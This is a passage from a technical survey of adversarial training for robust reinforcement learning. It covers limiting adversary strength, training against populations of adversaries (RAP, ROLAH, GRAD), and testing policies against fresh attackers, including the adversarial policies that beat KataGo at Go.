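| Place | Return under the worst attack | Return that must remain | Return after strength 0.05 | Return after strength 0.1 | Return after strength 0.3 | Strength allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
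| Narrow bridge | 0 | 60 | 90 | 40 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Open ground | 50 | 80 | 98 | 95 | 85 | 0.3 |

The best achievable returns are unknown for a neural policy, so Schott and colleagues use the returns of a slowly updated copy of the protagonist instead. An additional critic takes the strength as an input and predicts the return for 40 candidate strengths. The program then draws the strength from an exponential distribution, with 99 per cent of draws below the allowed maximum. The average draw is about 22 per cent of that maximum, so most disturbances are much milder than the definition suggests.

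The share $q$ also influences which route the protagonist takes. At least when the attacks use up their full allowance, a safer action has the higher expected return if its gain in the worst case exceeds $q/(1-q)$ times its loss in the undisturbed case. For example, a ledge might return 100 undisturbed and 0 in the worst case, while open ground returns 80 and 60. Open ground then has the higher expected return at $q=0.6$ (72 against 60), but the ledge does at $q=0.8$ (80 against 76).

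On HalfCheetah, intermediate values of $q$ gave the best results, with a peak at 0.6. Policies trained at one fixed strength did well near that strength and poorly at others. Training at random strengths covered a wider range, but the policy trained at $q=0.6$ got more reward than these policies at every strength tested under the main attack. All of these attacks altered the robot's observations, and the experiments used only three seeds. Schott and colleagues left attacks on the dynamics of simulated robots to later work. Their only example with altered dynamics is a small grid with known transition probabilities, where ordinary robust planning avoids the path to the goal and the version with $q=0.3$ reaches the goal.

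### Dividing the cost by the disturbance

The ratio objective of Lee and Lee has no schedule and no oracle. Their method, CoDRA, trains one critic for the total cost $J_1$ and another for the total squared disturbance $J_2$. Taking the logarithm of $J_1/J_2$ gives the adversary the update direction

$$\frac{\nabla J_1}{J_1}-\frac{\nabla J_2}{J_2}$$

while the protagonist still simply reduces $J_1$.

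The code adds 1 to both denominators to avoid dividing by zero, which changes the adversary's incentives. If the cost is 10 undisturbed and each unit of squared disturbance adds $m$, the adversary gains from pushing harder only if $m$ is above 11. At $m=5$ it stops pushing, and at $m=20$ it pushes as hard as its limit allows. In this simple case, the ratio determines only whether the adversary acts, so the designer's force limit still sets its strength.

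Lee and Lee used 20 training seeds per method and tested with a constant sideways force. On a double pendulum, the adversary's limit in training was 5, so only the last row is outside the training range.

| Constant force | CoDRA's cost | Lowest cost among the other methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 (random pushes) |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random pushes) |
| 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (RARL) |
| 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (RARL) |

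At a force of 4, the pendulum fell in 8 per cent of episodes with CoDRA and in at least 54 per cent with the other methods. At a force of 6, it fell in 78 per cent with CoDRA and in 87 to 100 per cent with the other methods, excluding training with random pushes, so most of CoDRA's advantage disappears just beyond the training limit. CoDRA also had the lowest cost for eight of nine combinations of link masses. For the ninth, a light lower link and a heavy upper one, its cost was 6.17, compared with 1.65 for a PR-MDP policy. Its average cost over all nine was not clearly better than that of training with random pushes.

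The top row suggests that part of the gain does not come from robustness. DDPG without an adversary had about 30 times CoDRA's cost on the undisturbed pendulum, so ordinary training was far from the best policy after its 100,000 steps. CoDRA's rescaled updates might have helped by themselves, but Lee and Lee did not test them without an adversary. On an easier single pendulum, CoDRA had a higher cost than DDPG both undisturbed (1.91 against 0.61) and under a force of 6 (34.1 against 28.8). Lee and Lee conclude that the method helps most where an unrestrained adversary would cause falls that the robot can't recover from.

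### What is left of the worst case

All these methods limit the adversary, which could leave the protagonist unprepared for the worst case. Reddi and colleagues argue that QARL avoids this because its adversary is fully rational by the end of training, so QARL finishes with the same game as RARL but reaches it more easily. This holds only if the temperature reaches its target. When they set the limit on each temperature change too low, the adversary was still partly random when training ended.

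The other methods change the game itself, so its solution may be a different policy. In the ledge example, the max-min objective leads to open ground, while training that preserves 80 per cent of the return leads to the ledge. Huang and colleagues defend the change by arguing that the protagonist learns nothing in an unsolvable environment. Their spacecraft results support this for short delays. Their policy's lead was clearest at delays of up to 3 steps. The adversary could impose delays of 10 steps, but beyond 4 all methods did so badly that Huang and colleagues left the results out. Lee and Lee claim no formal guarantee and note that a constant force is not a worst-case test.

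Training a neural policy against an unrestrained adversary provides no guarantee either, because RARL may never find the max-min policy. The practical evidence is the policy's return against a newly trained, full-strength adversary. The true worst-case return may be lower than this, but not higher. QARL and RACER both beat RARL on average in tests of this kind, but RACER's leads are uncertain and QARL's did not recur in the RACER experiments. The data support the claim that restraining the adversary can make training more reliable, but don't establish that the resulting policy has a better worst case than one from a successful run against an unrestrained adversary.

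### Choosing a budget from the expected disturbances

None of the automatic rules uses information about where the robot will work, so the designer has to supply it, and can do so in physical units.

1. *List the disturbances and convert them.* Suppose a 10 kg wheeled robot has a maximum motor force of 50 N and must carry up to 2 kg in gusts of up to 6 N. With the load and a headwind, it accelerates at $(50-6)/12$, or 3.7 m/s². The empty robot would do the same under an opposing force of about 13 N, so 13 N is the budget for an adversary that pushes on the body. For lost commands, the list should include how long each loss lasts. A PR-MDP with $\alpha=0.02$ matches a robot that loses 2 per cent of its commands at random, but it will practically never produce ten losses in a row.

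2. *Check that the task is possible.* Train an ordinary policy against a constant push at the limit, once for each main direction. If it fails even with plenty of training, the robot probably needs stronger motors or an easier task. Success is only a minimum requirement, because an adversary that reacts to the robot can do more harm than a constant push.

3. *Train at several strengths.* Half the budget, the full budget and one and a half times the budget would be about 7, 13 and 20 N here. Include policies trained with random pushes of the same size and with none, and use at least five seeds for each.

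4. *Compare returns with the adversary on and off.* If the return without the adversary collapses and doesn't recover, the adversary is too strong for this stage of training. If the adversary barely lowers the return of even an ordinarily trained policy, it is too weak or has not learned enough.

5. *Try a schedule before changing the objective.* If training fails at 13 N although the task is possible, start with a more random adversary or a smaller force and work up. Then check that the run ended at full strength, since a policy that only ever met 8 N has not trained for the 13 N on the list.

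6. *Choose by the return the robot needs.* Test the finished policies on the listed loads and gusts, and keep those that stay above the lowest acceptable return. Among these, take the one with the best nominal performance. The tests used for this choice have in effect become part of the tuning, so the final evaluation needs different ones.

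## Training against a population of adversaries

A budget limits the strength of the adversary's push but not its direction, and a protagonist that always meets the same push can learn to counter only that push. Vinitsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that walks east while an adversary blows wind at it from the north or the south. Adding invented payoffs turns their example into a game small enough to solve by hand, in which the robot picks one way of walking for the whole episode and the adversary picks one wind.

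| | North wind | South wind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lean north | 10 | −10 |
| Lean south | −10 | 10 |
| Walk low | 6 | 6 |

### Why a single wind fails

Walking low is the max-min choice because it guarantees a reward of 6. But if the wind always comes from the north, leaning north gives 10, so the robot learns to lean north. The adversary then gains by switching to a south wind, the robot learns to lean south, and the adversary switches back. Walking low is never the best reply to a wind the robot can predict, so the robot never learns to walk low if it and the adversary keep learning best replies to each other.

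If the north wind blows in a fraction $q$ of episodes, leaning north gives an average return of $20q-10$ and leaning south gives $10-20q$. Both are below 6 when $q$ lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The game therefore has an equilibrium in which the robot always walks low and only the adversary randomizes, using each wind in at least 20 per cent of episodes.

A standard random policy doesn't produce such a mix. In continuous control, an adversary's network typically outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve, and the program draws a new push from that curve at every step. The robot can predict the wind if the spread is small, and the pushes mostly cancel if it is large. Over 100 steps, unit pushes in random directions typically add up to about 10, while a steady wind of the same strength adds up to 100. Vinitsky and colleagues argue that neither a small nor a large spread prepares the robot for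 a strong, persistent wind from an unknown side.

With several adversaries, each can keep to its own wind direction, and the robot has no information about which one it will face. If three adversaries start in directions chosen by coin toss, there is a 75 per cent chance that both winds are present. Each wind then comes from at least a third of the adversaries, and walking low becomes the robot's best reply. If all three start on the same side, the robot leans that way, and any adversary that switches to the other wind lowers the robot's return by 20. But if all three switch together, they cycle as a single adversary would, so the method works only while the adversaries differ.

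### RAP: one adversary drawn for each episode

The method that Vinitsky and colleagues built on this idea is called RAP, for Robustness via Adversary Populations. With $\theta$ for the protagonist's weights, $\phi_i$ for those of adversary $i$ and $J$ for the protagonist's return, its objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J(\theta,\phi_i)$$

At the start of each episode, RAP picks one of the $n$ adversaries with equal probability, and that adversary adds its action to the protagonist's until the episode ends. After collecting a batch of episodes, RAP updates all the policies with PPO. The protagonist learns from every episode, and each adversary learns only from the episodes it played, with the reward negated. Nothing in the updates encourages the adversaries to differ, so RAP relies on their different random starting weights and on noise in the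 gradients.

The program clips the protagonist's action to between −1 and 1 and the adversary's to between −0.25 and 0.25 before adding them, so the protagonist can't make the adversary's action negligible by choosing very large actions. The point-mass example uses the same limits.

Choosing the learning rate and other settings is harder than in ordinary training, because a high return may only mean that the adversaries are weak. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore chose the settings by average return on validation tasks with altered mass and friction. They then trained ten seeds with those settings and ran eight tests that they had not used to choose them.

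#### Swapping adversaries between training runs

The swap test checks whether a protagonist has learned to handle this kind of disturbance in general or only the adversary it trained with. Vinitsky and colleagues ran each protagonist for 20 episodes against its own adversary and for 20 against the adversary from each of the other seeds. Protagonists trained with a single adversary had high returns against that adversary, but their returns collapsed against the others. All the adversaries had the same budget and applied disturbances in the same way, so the high returns at the end of training were not evidence of robustness.

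Protagonists trained with three adversaries kept most of their return whichever seed the adversaries came from. However, the test averages returns over the three adversaries from each seed, which could hide one that sharply lowers the return. For example, returns of 3,000, 3,000 and 300 average 2,100. The adversaries may also have been weaker, since each learned from only a third of the episodes. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that the improved returns under altered physics make it unlikely. Testing RAP's protagonists against the adversaries that had trained alone would have checked this more directly.

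#### Returns under altered friction

The eight held-out tests give some parts of the robot or the floor the highest friction in the validation range and the remaining parts the lowest. The highest and lowest values are 1.3 and 0.7 times normal friction for Hopper, and 0.9 and 0.1 times for HalfCheetah and Ant. The domain randomization baseline drew its training masses and frictions from the validation ranges, so it was trained on the validation tasks. The table shows average returns over the eight tests.

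| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 | 1636 |
| HalfCheetah | 5592 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 | 3656 |
| Ant | 2908 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 | 3613 |

Training against one adversary nearly doubled Hopper's return here but slightly lowered it on the validation tasks, from 1182 to 1094. It made almost no difference on HalfCheetah in either set of tasks. RARL had gained more from a single adversary, and Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that RARL's hand-picked force points explain the difference.

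On Hopper, three adversaries look as good as domain randomization, but the individual tests fall into two groups with very different results.

| Hopper tests | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five of the eight | 420 | 1166 | 2192 | 2148 | 1608 |
| The other three | 557 | 497 | 603 | 590 | 1683 |

RAP was far ahead on five tests and hardly better than no adversary on the other three. Domain randomization is the better choice for an engineer who cares about the worst test. The three failures probably share a cause, high foot friction. Two of them are labeled as having it. The third is labeled as having low foot friction, but the results table lists the last two tests in reverse order, and swapping their labels makes the failures match high foot friction exactly. In that case, RAP prepared the hopper for lower foot friction but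 not for higher.

On Ant, training against five adversaries worked no better than training against one. Policies trained against five scored about 130 points more on the four easier tests and about 125 fewer on the four harder ones. Policies trained against three scored 2 per cent higher than those trained against one, a negligible difference given standard deviations of up to 660 on single tests.

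The evidence for using a population is strongest on HalfCheetah, where policies trained against five adversaries did better than those trained against one on all eight tests. Their results also varied more, with standard deviations of 790 to 1,250 compared with 260 to 730, so an unlucky run with five adversaries can still score below a typical run with one.

#### Why domain randomization failed on HalfCheetah

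Domain randomization did worse than training without perturbation on HalfCheetah, even on the validation tasks (3864 against 5659). Vinitsky and colleagues found that the domain-randomized policy did comparatively well at very low friction and poorly elsewhere. They suggest that maximizing an average lets the policy concentrate on part of the range.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the policy's average was also low. The ordinarily trained policy had a much higher average over the same masses and frictions, so a method that maximized the average would have found something at least as good. Training must have failed to maximize it, and Vinitsky and colleagues also partly blame optimization difficulties. When they changed the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, domain randomization became the most robust method. The adversarial policies did not depend on this choice of range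 because they trained at normal friction, though they still depended on the force limit and on settings tuned on the validation tasks.

### Herding: learning from the worst few

RAP gives every adversary an equal share of the episodes, including any that have become harmless. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (Dong, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) introduces ROLAH, which trains the protagonist only against the $k$ adversaries that currently reduce its return most, with $k=3$ in a herd of ten. Suppose the protagonist's returns are 10, 40 and 70 against three adversaries and 90 against each of the other seven. RAP's objective is then 75, ROLAH's is 40, and the strict worst case is 10. EPOpt applies the same principle to simulator models by keeping only the worst episodes.

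In each iteration, ROLAH estimates the protagonist's return against all ten adversaries and updates the three against which the return is lowest. Because this update may change the ranking, it estimates the returns again and trains the protagonist against the new worst three. The other seven adversaries keep their weights, so they can still exploit the protagonist's old weaknesses. If the protagonist gets worse against one of them, its return falls and that adversary rejoins the worst three.

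Dong and colleagues also analyze how many fixed adversaries a herd needs. In one theorem, the herd's adversaries affect returns in clearly different ways, and every possible adversary differs from at least one of them by no more than $\varepsilon$. The worst adversary in the herd is then within $\varepsilon$ of the true worst case. They conclude that about $r_{\max}/\varepsilon$ adversaries are enough, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible difference in return between two adversaries. But their theorem gives this number as a minimum, and the actual number can be far larger. Suppose there are ten possible protagonist policies and the adversaries' effects on them can vary independently between 0 and 100. With $\varepsilon=10$, the formula gives ten adversaries, but a herd that meets the theorem's condition would need at least $5^{10}$, or nearly ten million.

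A second theorem covers random draws. If each draw has a probability $p$ of landing close enough to the worst adversary, the chance that all $m$ draws miss is $(1-p)^m$. For a 95 per cent chance that at least one of ten draws lands close enough, $p$ must be at least 26 per cent. If $p$ is 5 per cent, the herd needs 59 draws. Randomly initialized networks are unlikely to come near these probabilities. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition is practical to meet, so they train their adversaries.

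They then prove that, when all adversaries can learn, maximizing the return against the worst of ten has the same solutions as maximizing it against one. The same holds for RAP's average, because at the minimum every adversary is as harmful as the worst possible one. In the wind game, the max-min choice is to walk low regardless of the number of adversaries. A larger population therefore makes the solution easier to find without changing it. Averaging over the worst three matters only while the adversaries differ.

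In the experiments, adversaries applied forces to the body, as in RARL. After training, Dong and colleagues froze each protagonist and trained a new adversary against it. These are the normalized returns.

| Robot and algorithm | One adversary | RAP | ROLAH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper, TRPO | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| HalfCheetah, TRPO | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Walker2D, TRPO | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
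| Hopper, PPO | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Walker2D, PPO | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.71 |

ROLAH was clearly ahead in five of the six rows. The exception was PPO on Hopper, where a single adversary did as well as ROLAH's herd and better than RAP. RAP's protagonist also did worse there without any disturbance (0.87 against 0.97). This fits the suspicion that a single adversary works better when it applies well-placed forces than when it adds to the action.

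RAP may have been at a disadvantage in this comparison. Dong and colleagues list a batch of 4,000 steps and ten adversaries. If RAP divided that batch evenly, each adversary learned from about 400 steps per update, less than half of a full episode. The original RAP experiments used a batch of 100,000 steps, or about 33,000 for each of three adversaries. ROLAH plays against the whole herd twice per iteration, so if all methods ran for the same 500 iterations, ROLAH probably used many more episodes than RAP.

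A comparison within ROLAH avoids most of these problems. When Dong and colleagues updated all ten adversaries on Hopper instead of only the worst three, the return against a new adversary fell from 0.84 to 0.63, and the return without disturbance fell from 0.95 to 0.86. The protagonist performed poorly even against the worst adversary from its own herd. Freezing the seven other adversaries may help because it keeps old attacks available, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation separately.

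Two years later, in *Variational Adversarial Training Towards Policies with Improved Robustness*, the same team (Dong, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the worst single adversary with a worst-case distribution over adversaries. The protagonist maximizes a low quantile of its return under that distribution. The quantile addresses overoptimism, the error that arises when training fails to find the worst adversary. The distribution addresses a second error, in which one implausible adversary dominates. They observe that the two errors don't cancel out. They offer a version that needs less computation and report only a minimal loss in performance.

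### GRAD: keeping every policy and solving for the mix

RAP fixes the share of each adversary at $1/n$. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, calculate the shares instead. Their method, GRAD, builds on *double oracle*, a procedure that solves a large game by adding strategies to a small one. GRAD keeps a set of policies for each player and repeats four steps:

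1. Play every protagonist policy against every adversary policy and enter the average returns in a table.
2. Solve the table as a game, which gives a mixed strategy for each player.
3. Train a new protagonist against adversaries drawn from the adversary's mix, and a new adversary against protagonists drawn from the protagonist's mix.
4. Add both new policies to the sets.

In the wind game, this procedure finds the equilibrium within four rounds.

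| Round | Protagonist's policies | Winds | Value of the small game | What training adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Lean north | North | 10 | South wind |
| 2 | Lean north | North, south | −10 | Lean south |
| 3 | Lean north, lean south | North, south | 0 | Walk low |
| 4 | All three | North, south | 6 | Nothing |

The players can't cycle through the same strategies here because neither discards a strategy. In round 3 the adversary uses each wind half the time, which makes walking low the best reply for the first time.

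Liang and colleagues prove that GRAD reaches an approximate equilibrium if episodes have a fixed maximum length and the actions come from a finite list. The proof works because each round before the last must add at least one new policy, and only finitely many exist. The number of policies can still be very large, since even 10 states with 3 actions each allow 59,049 deterministic policies. The proof doesn't cover robots with continuous torques. GRAD also returns a mix of protagonist policies, so an engineer may have to draw one at the start of each episode.

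#### Disturbances that change slowly

GRAD's adversaries obey a limit on the change from one step to the next, as in the work by Zouitine and colleagues, except that here the limit applies to the disturbance itself instead of to a physical constant. If $p_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, the two limits are

$$\lVert p_t\rVert\le\varepsilon,\qquad \lVert p_{t+1}-p_t\rVert\le\bar\varepsilon$$

Liang and colleagues usually set $\bar\varepsilon=\varepsilon/5$. The adversary then needs ten steps to turn a full push in one direction into a full push in the other, so a full-strength wind cannot reverse in a single step. If $\bar\varepsilon$ is $2\varepsilon$ or more, the second limit has no effect.

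Adding a limit on an adversary can't make its best attack stronger, but it can make a good attack easier to find. Liang and colleagues tested this on WocaR-PPO, a policy trained to withstand false sensor readings. Adversaries did the most damage when the limit $\bar\varepsilon$ was 0.02 and less as it loosened, so those with looser limits hadn't found the worst attack available to them.

#### What GRAD achieved

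Liang and colleagues trained GRAD on five simulated robots and reported the median of ten seeds. On Humanoid, the most complex robot, GRAD's return was 17 per cent above the baselines, which included PR-MDP and NR-MDP policies, under an ordinary action adversary. It was 40 per cent above them when the adversary could change its perturbation only by a limited amount between steps. Against false sensor readings with the same kind of limit, GRAD's average return was 45 per cent above the strongest baseline.

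They also used three robots with altered physics to compare GRAD with RNAC, which trains on an uncertainty set of dynamics. Each cell gives the return in the normal simulator, then the return with altered physics.

| Robot and change | Better of two RNAC versions after the change | GRAD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper, stiffer leg joint | 3502, 2359 | 3482, 2692 |
| Walker, stiffer foot joint | 4248, 4129 | 4359, 4204 |
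| HalfCheetah, limited back motor | 5569, 1143 | 6047, 1369 |

On Hopper, GRAD kept 77 per cent of its return and RNAC kept 67 per cent. On the other two robots, the two methods kept similar shares of their return, so GRAD's lead there comes largely from its higher return in the normal simulator. Both methods lost more than three quarters of their return on HalfCheetah.

It is unclear how much GRAD's sets of policies contribute to its results. For sensor attacks, the baselines include one trained in alternation against a single adversary with the same limit on change, which is the right comparison. However, GRAD trained for 10 million steps on the three simpler robots and 20 million on Ant and Humanoid, while the alternating baselines trained for 2 million and 10 million.

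GRAD's protagonist also has a memory, a small recurrent network, which RAP's protagonist lacks. In the wind game, a robot with a memory could start low, sense where the wind comes from and then lean into it, earning a return close to 10. Vinitsky and colleagues propose giving RAP's protagonist a memory so that it can identify its adversary, but they haven't tried it.

### Why a population might help

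Vinitsky and colleagues say they have no convincing theory of why RAP works. They suggest that a population may approximate a mixed equilibrium, as in the wind game, or may raise the chance that one adversary is strong. For example, if each random start had a 30 per cent chance of producing a strong adversary, three starts would have a 66 per cent chance of producing at least one, and five would have an 83 per cent chance. A third possibility is that any variety of pushes prevents overfitting, whether or not the mix is close to an equilibrium.

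The swap test is evidence against adversary strength as the main explanation. Adversaries that trained alone were strong enough to defeat protagonists from other seeds, so those protagonists failed because each had trained against only one adversary. Herding fits the strength explanation better because it improves results by focusing on the worst adversaries, but it still uses three and keeps seven more in reserve.

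*Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024) provides related evidence from attacks on sensor readings. It found that earlier methods reached high worst-case robustness only occasionally, which suggests that many runs get stuck in poor solutions. Its own method rewards each new protagonist policy for behaving differently from those already found. This improved results even against the strongest known attack, although the method mainly aimed to improve robustness to milder ones. Because the method varied the protagonists rather than the adversaries, the result supports the general idea of escaping poor solutions more than it supports RAP's particular mechanism.

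Random starting weights may also produce less variety than RAP assumes. In *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), PPO policies trained independently on simulated robots ended up with the same behavior. Adding a term that pushes the policies apart made them more diverse but lowered their average performance, most visibly on HalfCheetah. The best policy still performed about as well as the best one from independent training. These policies were learning to walk, and the result may not hold for adversaries, particularly since the protagonist reacts to them. If it does hold, RAP's three adversaries may often be near copies of one another. Active Domain Randomization already uses a similar term to push its samplers apart.

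Three experiments could separate the explanations, provided that every version gets the same number of simulator steps.

| Experiment | If the mix matters | If one strong adversary matters | If any variety is enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One adversary that receives a random number, fixed for the episode | Matches the population | Little better than one ordinary adversary | Matches the population if the number changes the pushes |
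| A population from which only the strongest adversary plays | Loses most of the gain | Keeps the gain | Loses most of the gain |
| Random pushes that stay constant for the episode, with no learning | Helps only if they happen to resemble the right mix | Little gain | Matches the population |

Vinitsky and colleagues propose the first experiment themselves. A single network could then represent both winds, blowing north when the number is positive and south when it is negative. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Adversary* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a random adversary because existing methods often overfit to the perturbations they train on, but it studies teams of agents and altered observations. The third experiment needs the least computation, and any study of populations should include it. If constant random pushes work as well as three learned adversaries,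 the extra networks are unnecessary.

### Cost and the choice of size

When the total number of simulator steps is fixed, adding adversaries leaves each one with less data to learn from. Vinitsky and colleagues tried up to eleven adversaries on Hopper, with ten seeds for each population size. The held-out return rose up to three adversaries and roughly declined after that. With eleven, each adversary had about 9,000 steps per update, compared with 33,000 for each of three. They suspect that the return declined because the protagonist learned to exploit undertrained adversaries, but they didn't test this. A test would require raising the batch for eleven adversaries to about 367,000 steps, which is 3.7 times as much simulation.

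RAP adds little to the running time, since the program can process all the adversaries' networks in one batch, but the machines in these experiments ran out of memory at eleven adversaries. Reproducing the whole study, including the search for settings, would have cost about 180 dollars in rented computing time. A complete GRAD run, which trains all the policies in both sets, takes about 20 hours on one graphics processor for the simpler robots and about 40 for Ant and Humanoid. GRAD's table also grows quickly. With ten policies on each side it has 100 entries, and adding one more to each side requires another 21 sets of test episodes. Cutting the training of each new policy short saves time but, as *DiffFP* (2025) points out, fills the population with undertrained policies.

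The number of ways the robot can fail gives a rough idea of how many adversaries to use. If it can fall in four directions and each adversary settles on one at random, five adversaries have only a 23 per cent chance of covering all four, and ten have a 78 per cent chance. The chance will be higher if adversaries favour directions the others have missed, and lower if they copy one another.

Three adversaries is a reasonable first choice for RAP, with five as a comparison, because going from three to five improved results on HalfCheetah but not on Hopper or Ant. During training, it helps to run all the adversaries on the same few hundred saved states and compare their pushes. If the pushes are nearly identical, adding more adversaries won't help, and the designer can restart some of them or add a term that drives them apart. If the pushes differ but some adversaries no longer lower the protagonist's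 return, training only against the few that lower it most makes better use of the episodes.

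## Testing on perturbations absent from training

The training program logs the protagonist's return against its own adversary, but this return is poor evidence of robustness because it depends on both learners. It can be high because the adversary is weak, or because the protagonist has learned to counter only that adversary, as the swap test showed.

In *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), HalfCheetah policies trained in an NR-MDP averaged 10,990 against their own adversaries. Under changed friction and masses, the same method averaged 1,389, with −819 for the worst combination. Ordinary training without an adversary did better under these changes, averaging 2,351, with −546 for the worst combination.

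### Four meanings of "unseen"

Suppose a walker was trained at normal mass and friction against an adversary that pushed its feet with forces of up to 5 N. A tester could call any of the following disturbances unseen.

| Sense | Example | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New adversary of the same kind | A newly trained adversary pushes the feet with up to 5 N | The protagonist can handle more than one opponent | Everything beyond the adversary's limits |
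| Same kind, greater strength | Pushes of up to 10 N | Some margin if the designer set the budget too low | Other points of attack and other disturbances |
| Changed physical parameters | A torso 30 per cent heavier, or half the friction | Pushes prepared the walker for errors in these constants | Other constants and combinations |
| Different kind of disturbance | Commands that arrive three steps late | Robustness extends beyond the physics the designer had in mind | Every kind not tested |

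The rows aren't in order of difficulty. A slightly heavier torso may hurt performance less than a new adversary that reacts to every stumble. The tester also learns little from a collapse at 10 N unless another policy can survive that force, so the tester should train one at 10 N for comparison.

Whether a disturbance is unseen depends on the training method. A heavier torso is new to a walker trained only against pushes, but a walker trained with domain randomization may have had one in thousands of episodes. A comparison between methods should therefore list the disturbances each one used in training.

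### Steps 1 and 2: choose the settings, then freeze the protagonist

To choose the learning rate, the adversary budget and the stopping time, the tester needs a score that doesn't depend on the training adversary. The tester sets aside a *validation set* of perturbations, such as a range of masses and frictions, and keeps the settings that score best on it. The score should match the final aim. The average over the validation set, which Vinitsky and colleagues used, can favor a policy that fails badly at one extreme combination of mass and friction.

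Validation scores can rank the candidate settings but can't serve as the final result, because the best score is partly due to luck. If 20 settings all have a true score of 2,000 and the noise in each measurement has a standard deviation of 200, the highest measured score will be about 2,370 on average. Retraining the chosen setting with new seeds removes this luck, but the setting will still suit the validation perturbations better than other perturbations.

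The tester then freezes the protagonist's weights and any running averages that rescale its inputs. Zouitine and colleagues use the word robustness only for performance that holds up without further training, which a protagonist that kept learning during the test would not demonstrate. If the protagonist chose its actions partly at random in training, the tester also has to decide whether to keep the randomness. In the one-state NR-MDP example, removing the coin toss would make the protagonist easier to exploit. A protagonist with a memory can still adapt within an episode when its weights are frozen, and the test should allow this because the real robot could do the same.

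### Step 3: train fresh adversaries

This step estimates the protagonist's exploitability. As Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) explain in *Approximate Exploitability*, computing it exactly requires searching the whole game for the worst possible opponent, which is infeasible in large games. They instead train an opponent with reinforcement learning and search. In small games their estimate converged to the exact value, and in large ones the trained opponents learned to exploit both weak and strong agents, including an AlphaZero agent, which learns board games by playing against itself.

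A trained adversary can prove that a policy has a weakness, but its failure to find one is much less conclusive. A weak test adversary can therefore make the protagonist look more robust than it is, and can also reverse a comparison between policies. Suppose that after a million steps of adversary training, policy X still returns 2,100 and policy Y returns 1,900. After five million steps, X returns 600 and Y returns 1,800. X had the worse weakness, but it was harder to find, so a tester who stopped at a million steps would have picked the wrong policy. Plotting the return against the adversary's training steps helps, because a curve that is still falling at the end means the test was too short.

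The tester needs to train adversaries from several seeds against each protagonist, because any one adversary may miss a weakness. The tester should report each protagonist's lowest return over these adversaries, and only then average those minimums over protagonists from different training runs.

The adversary's settings need tuning too. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, found that the settings that produce the strongest attacker against one training method often produce a weak attacker against another. A tester who tunes the adversary against an old method and reuses its settings on a new one will therefore tend to find the new one more robust. Andam and colleagues ran 2,328 learned attackers against each agent, where earlier work typically used 30 to 200. Their attackers falsify the agent's observations, so the required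 number may differ for adversaries that apply forces, but the same bias could easily arise.

#### What new attackers did to defended Go programs

The clearest evidence for training new adversaries comes from the board game Go, where researchers attacked programs, repaired them and attacked them again. This line of work began with *Adversarial Policies* (2020), in which Gleave and co-authors trained opponents that exploited simulated humanoids which had learned to compete through self-play. Tseng, McLean and colleagues note in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) that these humanoids performed below human level, which left open whether a more capable agent would be safe.

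Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. With less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, they produced attackers that won more than 99 per cent of games when KataGo didn't search ahead, and more than 97 per cent when it searched enough to be superhuman. The same attackers lose to amateur human players, so KataGo's strength against normal opponents had not shown how exploitable it was.

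Tseng and colleagues then examined three defenses. In the first, KataGo's developer had added positions from the known attack to its training. For the other two, Tseng and colleagues ran nine alternating rounds of attack and defense on another copy of KataGo, and trained a program that used a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. They froze each defended program and trained new attackers against it. In the table, visits measure how much the program searches before a move.

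| Defended program | Visits per move | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, end of 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, end of 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Testing only with the old attackers would have made the defenses look much more robust. KataGo's defended version never lost to the original attacker, but training that attacker further against the defended version raised its win rate from 0 to 92 per cent, using 8 per cent of the computation spent on the defense. The program from the nine rounds lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. Another attacker, with less than 5 per cent of the program's training computation, beat it 81 per cent of the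 time without ever having met the versions from earlier rounds. The vision transformer lost 2.5 per cent of games to the original attacker at 512 visits.

The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did rather badly, which made the versions of the program from those rounds look more robust than they were. The attacker from the ninth and final round then beat every version, and Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

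The attackers' starting weights also affected which weaknesses they found. Attackers that started from a fully trained attacker mostly found variants of its strategy, while one that started from an early, half-trained attacker found a new type of weakness. People testing robots could likewise start some adversaries from the training adversary's weights and others from random weights.

Test conditions changed the results a great deal. The attacker that won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096. A single win rate or return against an adversary therefore means little without the test conditions and the attacker's budget. Tseng and colleagues state the budget as a share of the victim's training computation, and it would be easy to do the same for robots.

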